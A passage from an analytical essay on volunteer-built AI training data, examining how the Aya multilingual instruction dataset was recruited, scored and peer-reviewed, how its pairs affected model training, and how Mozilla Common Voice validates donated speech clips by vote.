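| A volunteer edited a pair from xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 | 1.4% |
| Total | 204,114 | 100% |

The first two rows overlap because the team released every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch, along with any improved versions of those pairs. A model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns from many unimproved answers alongside their corrections. Removing the edited versions of Aya's own pairs leaves about 160,000 pairs.

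An edited version had to have a Levenshtein distance of at least five from its source, meaning that it took at least five single-character insertions, deletions or replacements to turn one text into the other. The rule kept out near-duplicates, but it could also keep out short, important corrections. If a volunteer had answered "Was 1900 a leap year?" with "Yes" and an editor had changed only that word to "No", the distance would be three, and the release would contain only the wrong answer.

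The team also left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions. Of the 65 that remained, 31 are low-resource, meaning little digital text in them is available for training. English makes up about 2 percent of the dataset, compared with 42.8 percent of OpenAssistant's. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, has the most pairs, with 14,597, about three and a half times as many as English.

The lab released the Aya Collection at the same time, which is easily confused with the human-made dataset. The collection contains 513 million pairs in 114 languages, or about 2,500 for every pair in the human-made dataset. Willison (2024) observed on the day of the release that the collection appeared to be mostly automatically generated.

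Its pairs came from templates and translation. For the templated part, fluent speakers wrote a sentence with a gap, and a program filled the gap from an existing dataset. A single template, such as "Write a headline for this article: ...", turns a file of 50,000 news articles and their headlines into 50,000 pairs. The lab converted 44 datasets this way. It also translated 19 datasets with NLLB, an open translation model.

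Cohere later paid professional annotators to check and correct 200 such translated prompts in each of six languages. They had to edit 41 percent of the Arabic prompts and 86.5 percent of the Russian ones. These prompts were chosen for a test set because they should be easy to translate, so the translations in the collection are unlikely to be better.

The lab trained Aya 101, the model it released alongside the data, on a mixture of both kinds and others. According to Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance*, the mixture held 203 million examples, including some generated by another Cohere model. The volunteers' dataset accounts for about one in a thousand examples, but its share of the actual training may have been larger because the developers gave some sources more weight than others.

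### Recruiting through ambassadors

The project's website appealed to people's attachment to their language. In *About Aya*, Cohere For AI warned that the gap between languages could widen, asked readers to start by "contributing for your language", and directed anyone who was unsure to a Discord server. But an English web page reaches few speakers of Wolof or Kyrgyz, so the lab recruited mainly through people who knew speakers of such languages.

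Six volunteer regional leads ran this effort, two each for Europe and Latin America and one each for Africa and Asia. The lab invited people who were already active in its own or similar projects, and required only that they come from the region they would lead. The leads chose 84 language ambassadors over the course of the project, who had to be native speakers. Ambassadors recruited contributors, explained the task to them and kept them motivated. They also picked suitable texts and reported faults in the data that an outsider would miss. Some languages had several ambassadors and others had none.

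Singh and colleagues report that leads and ambassadors met every week. At another weekly session, newcomers saw good and bad examples, and everyone then submitted a few pairs there and then so that people who were stuck could ask for help. Many ambassadors also held weekly or fortnightly sessions where speakers of one language worked together online. A monthly meeting on technical progress was open to all. Between meetings, people talked on Discord, which had a channel for each region and language. Ambassadors recruited on WhatsApp, Facebook or whatever else was popular locally.

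Contributions varied greatly by region. Asian languages received 58.8 percent, African languages 27.4 percent, and Europe, Latin America and everything else the remaining 13.8 percent. The team mostly assigned contributions to regions by language rather than by where the volunteer lived, so a Telugu speaker in Toronto counted towards Asia. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic each belong to two regions, so for these the team used the contributor's country. The number of languages or leads cannot explain these differences, since Europe had two leads and 42 of the 101 languages on the original list, while Africa had one lead and 14 languages.

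Singh and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They suggest that volunteers in some places may give up more by donating their time, that attitudes to sharing data differ, and that people may work harder for a language that current technology serves badly. The last explanation seems likely to matter, since German speakers, for example, already had a decent chatbot in 2023.

Local institutions probably mattered too. Cohere For AI thanks nine partner organisations, all in Asia or Africa, for hosting events, providing resources or spreading the word. They include a student developer club in Surat, a college in Coimbatore and a Rotaract club at a Sri Lankan university. A club can bring students together in person, which a leaderboard can't do. The partnerships may also have formed where enthusiasm was already high.

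### The annotation site

The team built a website for the volunteers to work on and published its code. New users gave their country, age range, gender and dialects, and chose the languages they could write in. They did not have to pass a test or know anything about AI. The site offered three tasks: writing a new prompt-and-response pair, editing an existing one, and rating other people's edits.

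Editing also trained the volunteers, many of whom had never seen instruction-tuning data. The team loaded the site with about a million machine-translated pairs for people to correct, which showed them what a prompt and a completion look like. The release includes edited versions of fewer than 8,000 of these pairs, so the exercise produced little data. The guidelines asked for correct answers in full sentences and barred text written by language models.

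The site needed accounts to track points between visits, and at first people could sign in only with Discord. Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries, and people were reluctant to open an account with one company to help another. Registrations from several new countries jumped after the team added Google sign-in.

The team designed the site for phones as well as computers, and 46 percent of users reached it through a mobile browser. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the large share of people in poorer countries who go online by phone. A desktop-only site might have lost many of the speakers the project most wanted. But it is hard to type several paragraphs on a phone, and the organisers increasingly asked for completions of that length.

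### How many people took part

Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) described Aya as the work of 3,000 researchers in 119 countries, much as the lab did. Both figures come from the site's register, which listed 2,997 users and the countries where they said they lived. Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one registered user each, while India had 346. Many users were not researchers, since anyone fluent in a language could register, and those who registered did not have to write anything.

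Singh and colleagues do not say how many of the 2,997 people who registered contributed to the dataset, but their other figures imply an upper limit. An average of 24.75 people worked on each of the 65 languages, which gives a total of about 1,609. This counts twice anyone who worked in two languages, and 95 of the 130 people who contributed in English did so as a second language. The real number is therefore below 1,609 and may be closer to 1,500, or half of those who registered. A few hundred more may have written only in languages left out of the dataset or rated pairs without changing them.

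Cohere For AI also published the names of everyone who passed certain points totals, which gives the upper end of the scale.

| Level of participation | People |
|---|---|
| Registered on the site | 2,997 |
| Wrote or edited pairs in the released languages | at most about 1,600 |
| Earned at least 500 points | about 170 |
| Earned at least 1,000 points | about 135 |
| Earned at least 5,000 points | 24 |

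Volunteers were active on five days on average. Most were probably active on fewer, because a small group that stayed for months raised the average and many people submitted only one or two items. In many languages a few people wrote most of the data. If between 1,600 and 3,000 people were active for five days each over the eight months of data collection, then between 33 and 62 people were active on a typical day across all languages. That is less than one person per language, which made it hard for volunteers to check one another's work promptly and helps explain why the organisers arranged joint sessions.

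More than two-thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35. About 68 percent were men and 28.5 percent women. This gap was smaller than in OpenAssistant's survey, though Aya collected this information from everyone at registration.

### Points and what they rewarded

A volunteer earned two points for writing a new pair and up to three for working on an existing one: one for rating it thumbs up or down, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the completion. A person who wrote the leap-year question and a careful answer therefore got two points, while the next person could get three by rating the pair, rewording the question and adding a sentence to the answer.

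This scheme rewarded activity more than effort. A one-line pair earned as many points as a page-long one, and editors had a reason to change prompts that were already fine. Halfway through the project, Aya's organisers introduced the Aya Score, which ranked people partly by the ratings their work received. This brought Aya closer to OpenAssistant's system, which tied points to other volunteers' approval.

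Although editing earned more points, volunteers kept writing new pairs, which make up more than two-thirds of those released. They may have cared less about points than the organisers feared, or they may have found it easier to write about their own food and poetry than to repair a clumsy translation.

The points counted towards daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards, which users could filter by language, so that a Sinhala speaker competed with other Sinhala speakers. Every day a program on the Discord server posted the ten highest scorers, the totals for each region and the number of days left. Volunteers received a certificate and project clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 points, with a different package at each level. Sara Hooker, who ran the lab, is on the list for the 500-point level.

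Reaching 5,000 points took the equivalent of 2,500 new pairs. The professionals who corrected the translated test prompts earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour, Cohere's standard rate for complex annotation. If volunteers spent five minutes on each released pair, which is only a guess, paying them at that rate would have cost about 510,000 Canadian dollars. Research on credit for data work addresses whether certificates, clothing and a printed name are enough in return.

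### Why people joined and why some had to stop

Singh and colleagues write that community, identity and social justice motivated the volunteers, rather than money. They base this on stories from the project, not a survey. The Malagasy ambassador planned events in 2024 at which programmers would use the data to build speech-to-text apps for people who cannot read. The Telugu ambassador wanted chatbots to know the Sathakam, a traditional form of poetry that Telugu speakers learn at school, and told a Toronto newspaper that the group had included as many of these poems as it could find. More than one volunteer wrote pairs with their grandparents.

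In *From Reviewing Words to Building Africa's AI*, Kato Steven Mubiru, a Ugandan engineer, describes smaller work he did that also went into training Aya. He and a colleague checked words in a spreadsheet, and he took care because "it was our language on the line, the words my grandmother speaks". By the time he wrote this, he had gone on to lead the lab's African community and co-found a company. People who registered, wrote two pairs and left might describe their motives differently, but nobody seems to have asked them.

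Volunteers also argued with the coordinators about how the dataset should represent their languages and what counted as a separate language rather than a dialect. The list of languages changed depending on who volunteered. Wolof was not among the 101 languages the project first aimed for, but its speakers contributed enough for the team to include it.

A campaign that depends on a few dozen people per language can quickly lose coverage of one. Work on Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, who then withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. The Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of conflict. Elsewhere, power failures and weak internet connections cut volunteers off during meetings.

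The same conditions kept some volunteers from receiving their thank-you gifts. Canada Post, DHL and FedEx could not deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and shipping to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars per T-shirt. The organisers never managed to send gifts to these three places, so volunteers there received less than others who did the same work, although certificates and public credit did not need to be shipped.

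### What later projects kept and changed

The lab kept its ambassadors for Aya Expanse, a later family of models in 23 languages, but gave them a different job. Before the launch, it invited 110 ambassadors from 45 countries. Cohere For AI says they tested the model in their languages and publicised it. The lab used other models for much of the writing. In a method it calls multilingual arbitrage, several existing models answer the same prompt, an arbiter chooses the best answer, and the new model trains on it. The lab then trained the new model to prefer the best of these answers to the worst. OpenAssistant had asked volunteers to do the corresponding writing and ranking.

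Human effort shifted towards building tests, where a wrong answer does more harm because it distorts every model's score. Cohere's *Global MMLU* is a human-verified test in 42 languages. *Kaleidoscope*, a collection of 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages, many with pictures, came more directly from Aya's community. Its open call, much like Aya's, brought in contributors from 20 countries, most of them independent researchers from the lab's community (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025).

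The contributors to *Kaleidoscope* gathered real exams written by teachers and other experts instead of writing questions themselves, which gave the answers an authority that volunteers' answers would lack. Two people checked each exam independently, and it was included only if both approved. Language models helped to extract questions from scanned pages, and people checked the results. At the end, two more people reviewed the files. When every model failed a question, the team looked for a missing picture or a wrong answer key, and if it found a fault, it reviewed the whole exam.

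This approach was stricter than Aya's but reached fewer neglected languages. Gathering exams works only where someone has already published suitable ones. Only two of the 18 languages, Telugu and Nepali, are low-resource by the project's own classification, compared with nearly half of Aya's. Nepali has 126 questions, while Portuguese, Serbian and Persian have 2,000 each.

Expedition Aya, which the lab held in 2024, 2025 and 2026, changed the design more. Volunteers form small teams, each with its own leaders, and finish a research project within weeks. Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading* describes how Ahmad Anis, Aya's Urdu ambassador, became a co-lead for Asia and helped lead an expedition team that built small language models. Cohere Labs also reports that Jebish Purbey, a volunteer from Nepal, worked on *Kaleidoscope* and an earlier test called INCLUDE, and is an author of the resulting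 papers. Projects like these offer more than a leaderboard does to volunteers who want a research career, but less to someone who speaks good Malagasy and only has an hour to spare.

Cohere Labs still runs its community on Discord through volunteer leads and now counts 4,500 members from 150 countries. Roles have become more formal since Aya, when people could become ambassadors at almost any point. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community Leads* asks for a commitment of at least three months and two or three leads per programme, so that a programme does not depend on one person.

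Some members now build datasets with the lab's support. Slator's *Cohere Labs Launches Vision-Language Dataset for African Languages* reports on AfriAya, a project led by Mubiru and Bronson Bakunga to build a set of pictures and captions. It began with 13 African languages and is meant to reach 25. Mubiru told Slator that the project grew out of the problem of making good data "when traditional crowdsourcing hits a bottleneck".

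Cohere also hires annotators for some of the same kinds of work. Its job advertisement *AI Data Trainer* offered 30 US dollars an hour for annotation in Najdi Arabic, a dialect of central Saudi Arabia. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist Simplified Chinese Mandarin* requires applicants for a similar contract in Chinese to submit writing samples and pass an annotation test, whereas Aya's volunteers only had to say which languages they spoke.

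## Aya: what peer review measured and what it missed

Aya had no entry test, so it relied on its volunteers to catch one another's mistakes. Singh and colleagues describe no attention tests and no items with known answers. Nearly everything they report about data quality comes from volunteers' votes on each other's work.

### From a new pair to a rated edit

Suppose a volunteer writes the prompt "Was 1900 a leap year?" and the completion "No." Her pair could pass through three stages:

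1. She submits the pair, and the site offers it to other speakers of the language for editing, along with machine-translated pairs and pairs from older collections.
2. A second speaker gives the pair a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If he thinks it is good, he moves on. Otherwise he rewrites the prompt, the completion or both, perhaps adding the rule about centuries.
3. A third speaker sees both versions and the name of the editor. She rates the edited prompt and completion from 1, much worse than the original, to 5, much better. A 3 means no noticeable difference. After any rating below 5 she can rewrite the pair again, and a comment box lets her explain her rating.

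Aya took this sequence from find-fix-verify but loosened it. The same person found and fixed each fault, there was no minimum number of votes, and the project did not use the votes to decide what to release.

Aya's release rules included every new pair in a language with at least 50 contributions, however many people had voted it down. They included an edited pair if the editor had changed at least five characters, even if the next reviewer thought the edit had made it worse. Peer review could therefore add a better version of a bad pair to the dataset but could not remove the bad one. OpenAssistant, by contrast, required three reviews of each message and removed messages that several people marked as spam.

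The lab reviewed other material more strictly. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least two reviewers inspected every template in an enlarged version of xP3, with a third to settle disagreements. The lab discarded 50.2 percent of the English templates and 35.9 percent of the multilingual ones for faults such as bad grammar or nearly empty answers. A single template can generate thousands of pairs, so reviewing one closely can affect far more data than reviewing one volunteer's question.

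The published figures do not show how many of the volunteers' pairs anyone reviewed. The release contains 138,844 new pairs and 43,641 edited versions of them. Even if nobody edited the same pair twice, 95,203 new pairs, or 69 percent, have no edited version. Some of these probably got a thumbs up, some got a correction of fewer than five characters, and some may never have had a second reader, but the figures do not separate these cases.

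### Two definitions of the Aya Score

The organisers added the Aya Score to the leaderboard halfway through the project to reward quality as well as quantity. According to the paper's main text, the site calculates the score by averaging the ratings that other people gave each of a volunteer's examples, then averaging those results.

Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. Three reviewers give a volunteer's first pair 1, 1 and 0, and one reviewer gives her second pair 1. The first pair averages 0.67 and the second 1, so her score is 0.83. Pooling all four votes would give 0.75. Averaging each pair's votes first keeps a pair with many reviews from dominating the score. But it also makes the single vote on the second pair count as much as the three votes on the first combined, and in a campaign short of reviewers, many pairs will have had only one vote.

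An appendix to the paper defines the score differently:

score = max(0, average edit rating − 3) × number of edits + (approved new pairs / reviewed new pairs) × number of new pairs

Here ratings act as weights on the amount of work. The two definitions can rank the same people in opposite orders, as three invented volunteers show:

| Volunteer's work | Share approved, or average rating | Score under the formula |
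|---|---|---|
| 100 new pairs | 95% approved | 95 |
| 1,000 new pairs | 60% approved | 600 |
| 100 edits | 4.5 out of 5 | 150 |

The first volunteer is a much more careful writer than the second, and a plain average would rank her higher. The formula ranks her far below the second, whose reviewers rejected two pairs in five. The site probably used this formula, because a leaderboard of plain averages would have placed anyone with a single approved pair at the top.

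The formula also applies the approval rate of a contributor's reviewed pairs to their unreviewed ones. A volunteer with 3,000 new pairs, of which others had reviewed 20 and approved 18, would score 2,700. The standard for edits was stricter, since a change that reviewers found neither better nor worse earned nothing, but a top-rated edit was worth twice as much as an approved new pair. Reviewers compared each edit with what it replaced, so the surest way to a high rating was to repair a very bad pair, which is sensible to reward.

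### An approval ratio of 0.81

The organisers also used the thumbs up and down votes from the editing stage to compare sources of data. They calculated an approval ratio for each of the 40 datasets that had at least 20 votes. Pairs that volunteers had written for Aya scored highest, at about 0.81, and the xP3 datasets lowest, at about 0.50. Most datasets scored above 0.5, including every translated one.

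Twenty votes give only a rough estimate of a single dataset's approval ratio. If speakers of a language would approve exactly half of the dataset, the ratio from 20 votes will fall between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 19 cases out of 20. The gap between Aya's own pairs and xP3 as groups is too wide to dismiss as sampling error, so it needs another explanation.

The raters belonged to the community whose work they were rating. Many had learned what a good pair looks like in the same weekly sessions as the people who wrote the pairs, and in a small language they may well have known who had written what. They also applied Aya's guidelines, which called for full sentences, to collections whose makers had never seen those guidelines. In one xP3 dataset, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the average completion is four characters long. A correct "No" to the leap-year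 question also breaks the guideline, so a conscientious volunteer had grounds to vote it down. Some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.50 must reflect this difference in style.

A thumbs up did not always mean that a pair needed no work, either. The guidelines told volunteers to approve a good pair and leave it alone, but many probably approved pairs and then edited them anyway, to improve them or to earn the extra points. If they had edited only pairs they disapproved of, each of the 43,641 edits of Aya's own pairs would have come with a negative vote. Only 19 percent of votes were negative, so there would have been at least 230,000 votes in total. The site probably did not collect that many, since the whole dataset has only 204,114 pairs.

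The votes on translated data also look lenient next to the work of paid annotators. Volunteers approved every translated dataset more often than not, but the professionals who corrected Aya's translated test prompts changed at least 60 percent of them in five of the six languages. The two groups read different texts, and many of the professionals' changes were small. In French they edited 84.5 percent of the prompts but only about 6 percent of the words, but in Russian they changed 37 percent of the words.

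A prompt-completion pair can follow the rules on form and still be wrong. The dataset's documentation illustrates the data format with the prompt "What day is followed by Saturday?" and the completion "Saturday is followed by Sunday." The right answer is Friday, but the completion is a full, grammatical sentence on the right subject, so a hurried reviewer would approve it.

Speakers from outside the project could have given a fairer comparison by rating correctness and style separately for a mixture of pairs, without knowing where each pair came from.

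### Longer answers after the score

After the Aya Score appeared, volunteers submitted more completions and wrote markedly longer ones. Singh and colleagues treat both changes as effects of the score. They may be right, but the project had no control group. Everyone saw the new leaderboard from the same date, so anything else that changed around then could also explain them.

The instructions are the most obvious possible explanation for the longer completions. Volunteers who edited pairs were urged to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and following that advice makes completions longer with or without a leaderboard. The mix of volunteers also changed. Most were busiest just after joining and then drifted away, while a small group stayed for months, so those writing in the second half were not a representative sample of those who wrote in the first.

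The overall average could have risen just because the mix of languages changed. Yoruba completions in the dataset are on average about 26 times as long as their prompts, and Urdu completions nearly 14 times as long, while Japanese completions are about a third shorter than their prompts. If Yoruba speakers contributed more than usual for a few weeks, the average would rise without anyone changing how they write.

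Editing made completions longer, by 25 percent on average and by 40 percent for pairs first written for Aya, but this does not by itself show that they got better. Across the dataset, the length of a pair and its approval ratio have a correlation of 0.27, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of how much long, complete answers matter to people. That correlation is weak. In a linear fit, length would account for about 7 percent of the variation in approval (0.27 squared).

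The guidelines could also explain the correlation, because they told reviewers to prefer full sentences and encouraged them to add detail. Reviewers who followed them would produce a link between length and approval even if they didn't prefer long answers themselves. The same pairs might have shown a weaker link under OpenAssistant's guidelines, which told reviewers not to judge an answer by its length.

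A proper test would have been easy to run. The site could have shown the score to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers for a month. Speakers could then have compared samples from both halves without knowing which half each pair came from.

### 3,684 contributions in the wrong format

One contributor made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic without understanding what a prompt was. They used a passage as the prompt and the next part of it as the completion. A model trained on such pairs learns to continue whatever text it receives. Base models already do this, and instruction tuning is supposed to change it.

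The mistake is as clear a failure of peer review as any in the paper, because a single look at the guidelines would have exposed it. Reviewers who saw one of these pairs could vote it down or rewrite it, but their votes applied only to that pair. The site had a leaderboard for its most productive volunteers but no equivalent of OpenAssistant's Trollboard, which drew moderators' attention to people whose work kept attracting complaints. A total of 3,684 contributions was enough to pass the second of the project's three milestones for thank-you gifts, set at 1,000.

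The fix would also have been simple. Singh and colleagues note that adding an opening such as "Complete the following partial extract of text:" would have made each passage a proper request, and a short program could have added it to all of them at once. They say "at least one" contributor submitted passages this way, and accept that some wrongly formatted examples probably reached the release. This contributor would surely have adjusted after ten pairs if someone had explained the problem. A welcome session taught newcomers what good and bad pairs looked like, but nobody had to attend it before starting.

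### Languages with five writers or fewer

Half of the 65 languages had 15 annotators or fewer. In 12 languages, five people or fewer made all the contributions. In Zulu and in Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing. The work was spread most evenly in Malagasy, Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese. The project set no quotas, so each volunteer's share depended on enthusiasm and free time.

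Peer review can hardly have meant anything in Zulu and Sindhi. Another speaker could have voted on the pairs without contributing any text, but Singh and colleagues mention no such person and no arrangement for bringing in reviewers from elsewhere. If nobody voted, the Aya Score is undefined, because the share of approved pairs is zero divided by zero. Both languages passed the 50-contribution rule, which one determined person can satisfy in a few evenings.

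With five writers, review is possible but uneven. Suppose they produce 1,000 pairs, 600 of them by one person, and each pair needs two reviewers other than its author. That requires 2,000 reviews. The busiest writer can review the other 400 pairs once each, which leaves 1,600 reviews for the remaining four people, or four for every pair they wrote. Volunteers with little time to write are unlikely to have time for that much reviewing, so the person who contributes most to the language's data is also the one whose work the others are least able to check.

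The reviewers in such a group also stop being independent. They attend the same sessions, their names appear beside their edits, and each reviews a colleague who will soon review them. A shared misunderstanding, or a wish to stay on good terms, would raise everyone's ratings.

A stricter release rule requiring at least six contributors per language would have removed 12 languages, and a volunteer's 500 good pairs in Zulu are worth having even if no one else has read them. The paper charts how much of each language's data came from its busiest contributors, which lets a developer see where one person's habits may dominate. Reporting the number of reviews each language received would have been just as useful.

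### Gaps that votes on single pairs cannot reveal

Volunteers voted on one pair at a time, so their votes could not reveal which topics were missing from the dataset. Singh and colleagues give the example of French, where the pairs might contain plenty about the history, food and songs of France but very little about French-speaking life in Québec, Togo or Senegal. Each of those pairs could still deserve its thumbs up. The risk of such gaps is greatest in languages where a handful of people wrote most of the data, because the data then mainly reflects their interests.

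Malay is among the larger Southeast Asian languages in the Aya dataset, yet nobody contributed in the regional dialects that people speak in several Malaysian states. Only 6.6 percent of registered users named any dialect. The project also kept languages separate to make sorting easier, although many multilingual people switch between two languages in a single conversation.

Some choices had no correct answer for reviewers to enforce. In Japanese, Javanese, Yoruba and some other languages, speakers must decide how formally to address someone. The organisers left this decision to each writer and suggested imagining what kind of voice a chatbot should have. That was reasonable, but how formally a model addresses people in a small language may depend on the choices of one or two writers.

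The site's design left other gaps. It had no button for moving a pair filed under the wrong language, and no flag for toxic or offensive text. Singh and colleagues consider the risk of toxic text fairly low, because volunteers reviewed so much of the data and nobody reported hateful speech during the eight months of collection. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a site without a flag will receive few. A malicious volunteer could also have submitted harmful examples, and limited peer review would not reliably have stopped them.

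The Aya paper acknowledges that there is "no guarantee that every entry was audited". The dataset's documentation mentions a final phase in which people checked samples, but gives no results from it. An error rate from that phase, estimated from a random sample as in manual audits, would have been more informative about the data than the approval ratio.

### How the volunteers' pairs affected the model

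If people wrote better data than machines did, training a model on more human-written data might improve it. Üstün and colleagues tested this while developing Aya 101. They started from mT5, an open model that Google had trained on 101 languages. Wolof was not one of them, so the lab could not use the pairs that Wolof speakers had contributed. That left 199,500 volunteer pairs, enough to fill about 0.7 percent of a training run of 25 million examples.

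The team therefore repeated them. It trained three versions of the model, each with a different recipe, and raised the volunteers' share to between 10 and 25 percent:

| | Human-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training from volunteers' pairs | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Times the model saw each pair, roughly | 31 | 25 | 13 |
| Reasoning and language tests, % correct | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
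| Translation into English, spBLEU | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Summarisation, RougeLsum | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Question answering, F1 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

(The last three rows use standard scores for how closely a model's output matches a reference answer, and higher is better.)

Üstün and colleagues write that the human-heavy version commonly had the lowest average of the three. They attribute this to repetition rather than the quality of the pairs, since a model trained on the same example more than 30 times may start to memorise it. The scores in the table support neither point very well. The human-heavy version scores lowest only on the first set of tests, where it trails the translation-heavy one by less than a tenth of a point. The template-heavy version was trained on each volunteer pair about 25 times, nearly as often, yet came first on three of the four measures.

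The comparison could not isolate the value of human writing because each recipe changed the share of every source at once. A version with more volunteer pairs also had fewer translated or templated ones. The translation-heavy version probably led in translation because it had a larger share of text in other languages. The results most clearly show that 199,500 pairs were too few to train a good model in 64 languages on their own.

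A second experiment is more favourable to the volunteers' data. The team began with a model trained only on the enlarged xP3, then added templates, then translated data and finally the volunteers' pairs. Adding templates and removing bad ones from xP3 brought most of the improvement on tests with fixed answers, while translated data brought most of the improvement in translation. On open-ended requests, where GPT-4 compared the models' answers, each addition helped, including the volunteers' pairs. This fits OpenAssistant's results, where human conversations made a better chatbot without improving exam results.

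This evidence is weaker, though, because GPT-4 was the judge. The team also had paid annotators compare Aya 101 with older models and found that GPT-4 favoured Aya more consistently than people did, sometimes overlooking serious errors. Aya's answers were usually longer, and the team accepts that this probably swayed GPT-4 to some extent. If the volunteers' pairs taught the model to write longer answers, some of their apparent benefit may reflect a preference for length, which was also present in the guidelines and the approval votes.

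The lab chose the translation-heavy recipe for the released model, so the volunteers' pairs made up 10 percent of its training, far more than their share of the data. The paid annotators reported that the model repeated itself, drifted off the subject, got facts wrong and made grammar mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated data caused many of these faults. If so, that would be a good argument for human writing, but they did not test it.

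### Later tests and uses

*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared native and translated data more directly. It trained eight models and tested them on nine benchmarks, with Aya as the native data. The two kinds of data led to different results on several benchmarks, especially when the model was already strong. The paper also suggests ways to reduce the harm when only translated data is available, such as training in several languages at once. The results support Aya's decision to have people write in their own languages, but they do not show whether peer review helped, because the paper did not compare reviewed pairs with unreviewed ones.

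Other developers have mostly accepted the pairs without checking them. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose makers used Aya's English, French, German, Italian and Spanish pairs and classed them as data with basic content that came from people. These languages have many other sources of text, so Aya was convenient rather than essential.

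For smaller languages, the shortage of pairs matters more than their quality. *BYOL* (2026) set out to build models for Māori and for Chichewa, which is spoken mainly in Malawi. Aya has only 688 pairs in Chichewa, so the team machine-translated Aya pairs from five well-resourced languages. This gave 10,884 examples in Chichewa, or about 16 for every pair that a Chichewa speaker had written, and added to the translated data that Aya's founders had wanted to get away from.

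*InstructLR* (2025) shows another way to use very few speakers, in this case five volunteers who read and write Zarma, a language of Niger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50,000 drafts, and a second Gemini model checked them against 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries. The second model marked 4,563 drafts as most in need of attention and corrected another 2,535 itself. Of those 2,535, 78 percent had already been correct and the rest needed only small typographic changes.

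The project also measured agreement among its annotators, which Singh and colleagues did not report for Aya. On 351 samples, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of annotators, was 0.793. That is high agreement for five people, though they could still have shared a mistake. The checker left about 43,000 drafts unflagged, and their quality depends on how well Gemini knew Zarma. Five volunteers could not have written 50,000 pairs by hand, but what speakers wrote in Aya's smallest languages at least started with someone who knew the language.

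## Common Voice: two-vote checking of donated speech

Common Voice is a speech project started by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers visit its website to read sentences aloud and check other people's readings, and developers use the results to train programs that turn speech into text. Aya released a volunteer's pair regardless of what other volunteers thought of it, but Common Voice gives every recording it releases a status, and two votes are usually enough to decide whether that status is "validated".

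To add a language, Mozilla Common Voice asks people who speak it to translate the website and then collect sentences to be read aloud. Volunteers vote on new sentences as well as on recordings. The site shows a reader one sentence, such as "The following four referee pairs were selected", and saves her reading as a clip. English clips last about five seconds on average. Another volunteer sees the same sentence, plays the clip and votes yes or no. Checking a clip is far easier than judging a chatbot's answer, because the reviewer only has to compare the recording with the sentence on the screen.

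Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the collection held 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, of which volunteers had approved 25,886 hours. The June 2026 edition of *Release live* added 598 hours and four languages, including Khmer and Afaan Oromo. A newer branch of the project asks people to answer questions in their own words. Mozilla again held back the English part in December 2025 because of quality problems.

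Contributors normally receive no pay, but in *Datasets, a Public API and more coming in 2025* (2025), Mozilla Common Voice invited them to apply for honorariums towards collecting data and reaching more speakers. The recordings carry a CC0 licence, which waives copyright, so a company can build a product on them without crediting anyone.

Access to the files is now more restricted than the licence suggests. Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has distributed them only through Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where developers must open an account and accept terms of service. The datasets' documentation forbids users to identify speakers or re-host the files. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported that the platform would start with Common Voice's recordings, from more than a million people. Other groups can publish there under their own terms, which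 matters to communities that want to keep control of their recordings.

### How the votes add up

A clip passes once two people approve it and fails once two people reject it. If the first two disagree, a third person decides. A reply in *How clips validation works?* on Mozilla's forum calls this a "2 out of 3 rule" and traces it to research on crowdsourcing.

Suppose reviewers wrongly approve a bad clip 20 percent of the time, and wrongly reject a good one equally often. If they err independently, the rule gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three such reviewers, which is right 89.6 percent of the time. So 10.4 percent of bad clips pass and 10.4 percent of good clips fail. If a tenth of all clips are bad, 1,000 clips end up like this:

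| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good clips | 806 | 94 |
| 100 bad clips | 10 | 90 |

Review reduces the share of bad clips from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent among accepted clips, with only a few seconds of listening and an average of 2.3 votes per clip. However, slightly more than half of the rejected clips are good, as the right-hand column shows. Developers can recover some of these because Mozilla releases the rejected clips in a separate file.

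The real error rates are unknown, but the English data provides some evidence. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), the documentation of the March 2026 release, lists 1,881,067 validated English clips and 310,527 invalidated ones, so volunteers rejected 14 percent of the clips on which they reached a decision. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 percent of good clips and wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad ones, that rejection rate implies that just under 5 percent of the clips were bad and about 70 percent of the rejected ones were fine. More careful reviewers and a larger share of bad clips could produce the same rejection rate.

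The site doesn't always stop at three votes. *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?* explains that many people may review at the same moment, so a clip can collect two votes each way before the site withdraws it. The program that prepares each release counts a tied clip as invalid. A clip with more approvals than rejections passes, even if the vote is 101 to 100. The volunteer who described this thought such a split should itself count as a sign of trouble.

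Reviewers have also disagreed about what they are voting on. In *Precise meaning of thumbs up/thumbs down when validating*, a newcomer asked whether approval meant that the speaker was genuinely trying to read the sentence, that the words were intelligible, or that there were no mistakes. The answer matters for people with strong foreign accents, because if lenient reviewers approve their recordings and strict ones do not, acceptance depends on which reviewers check them.

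### The backlog

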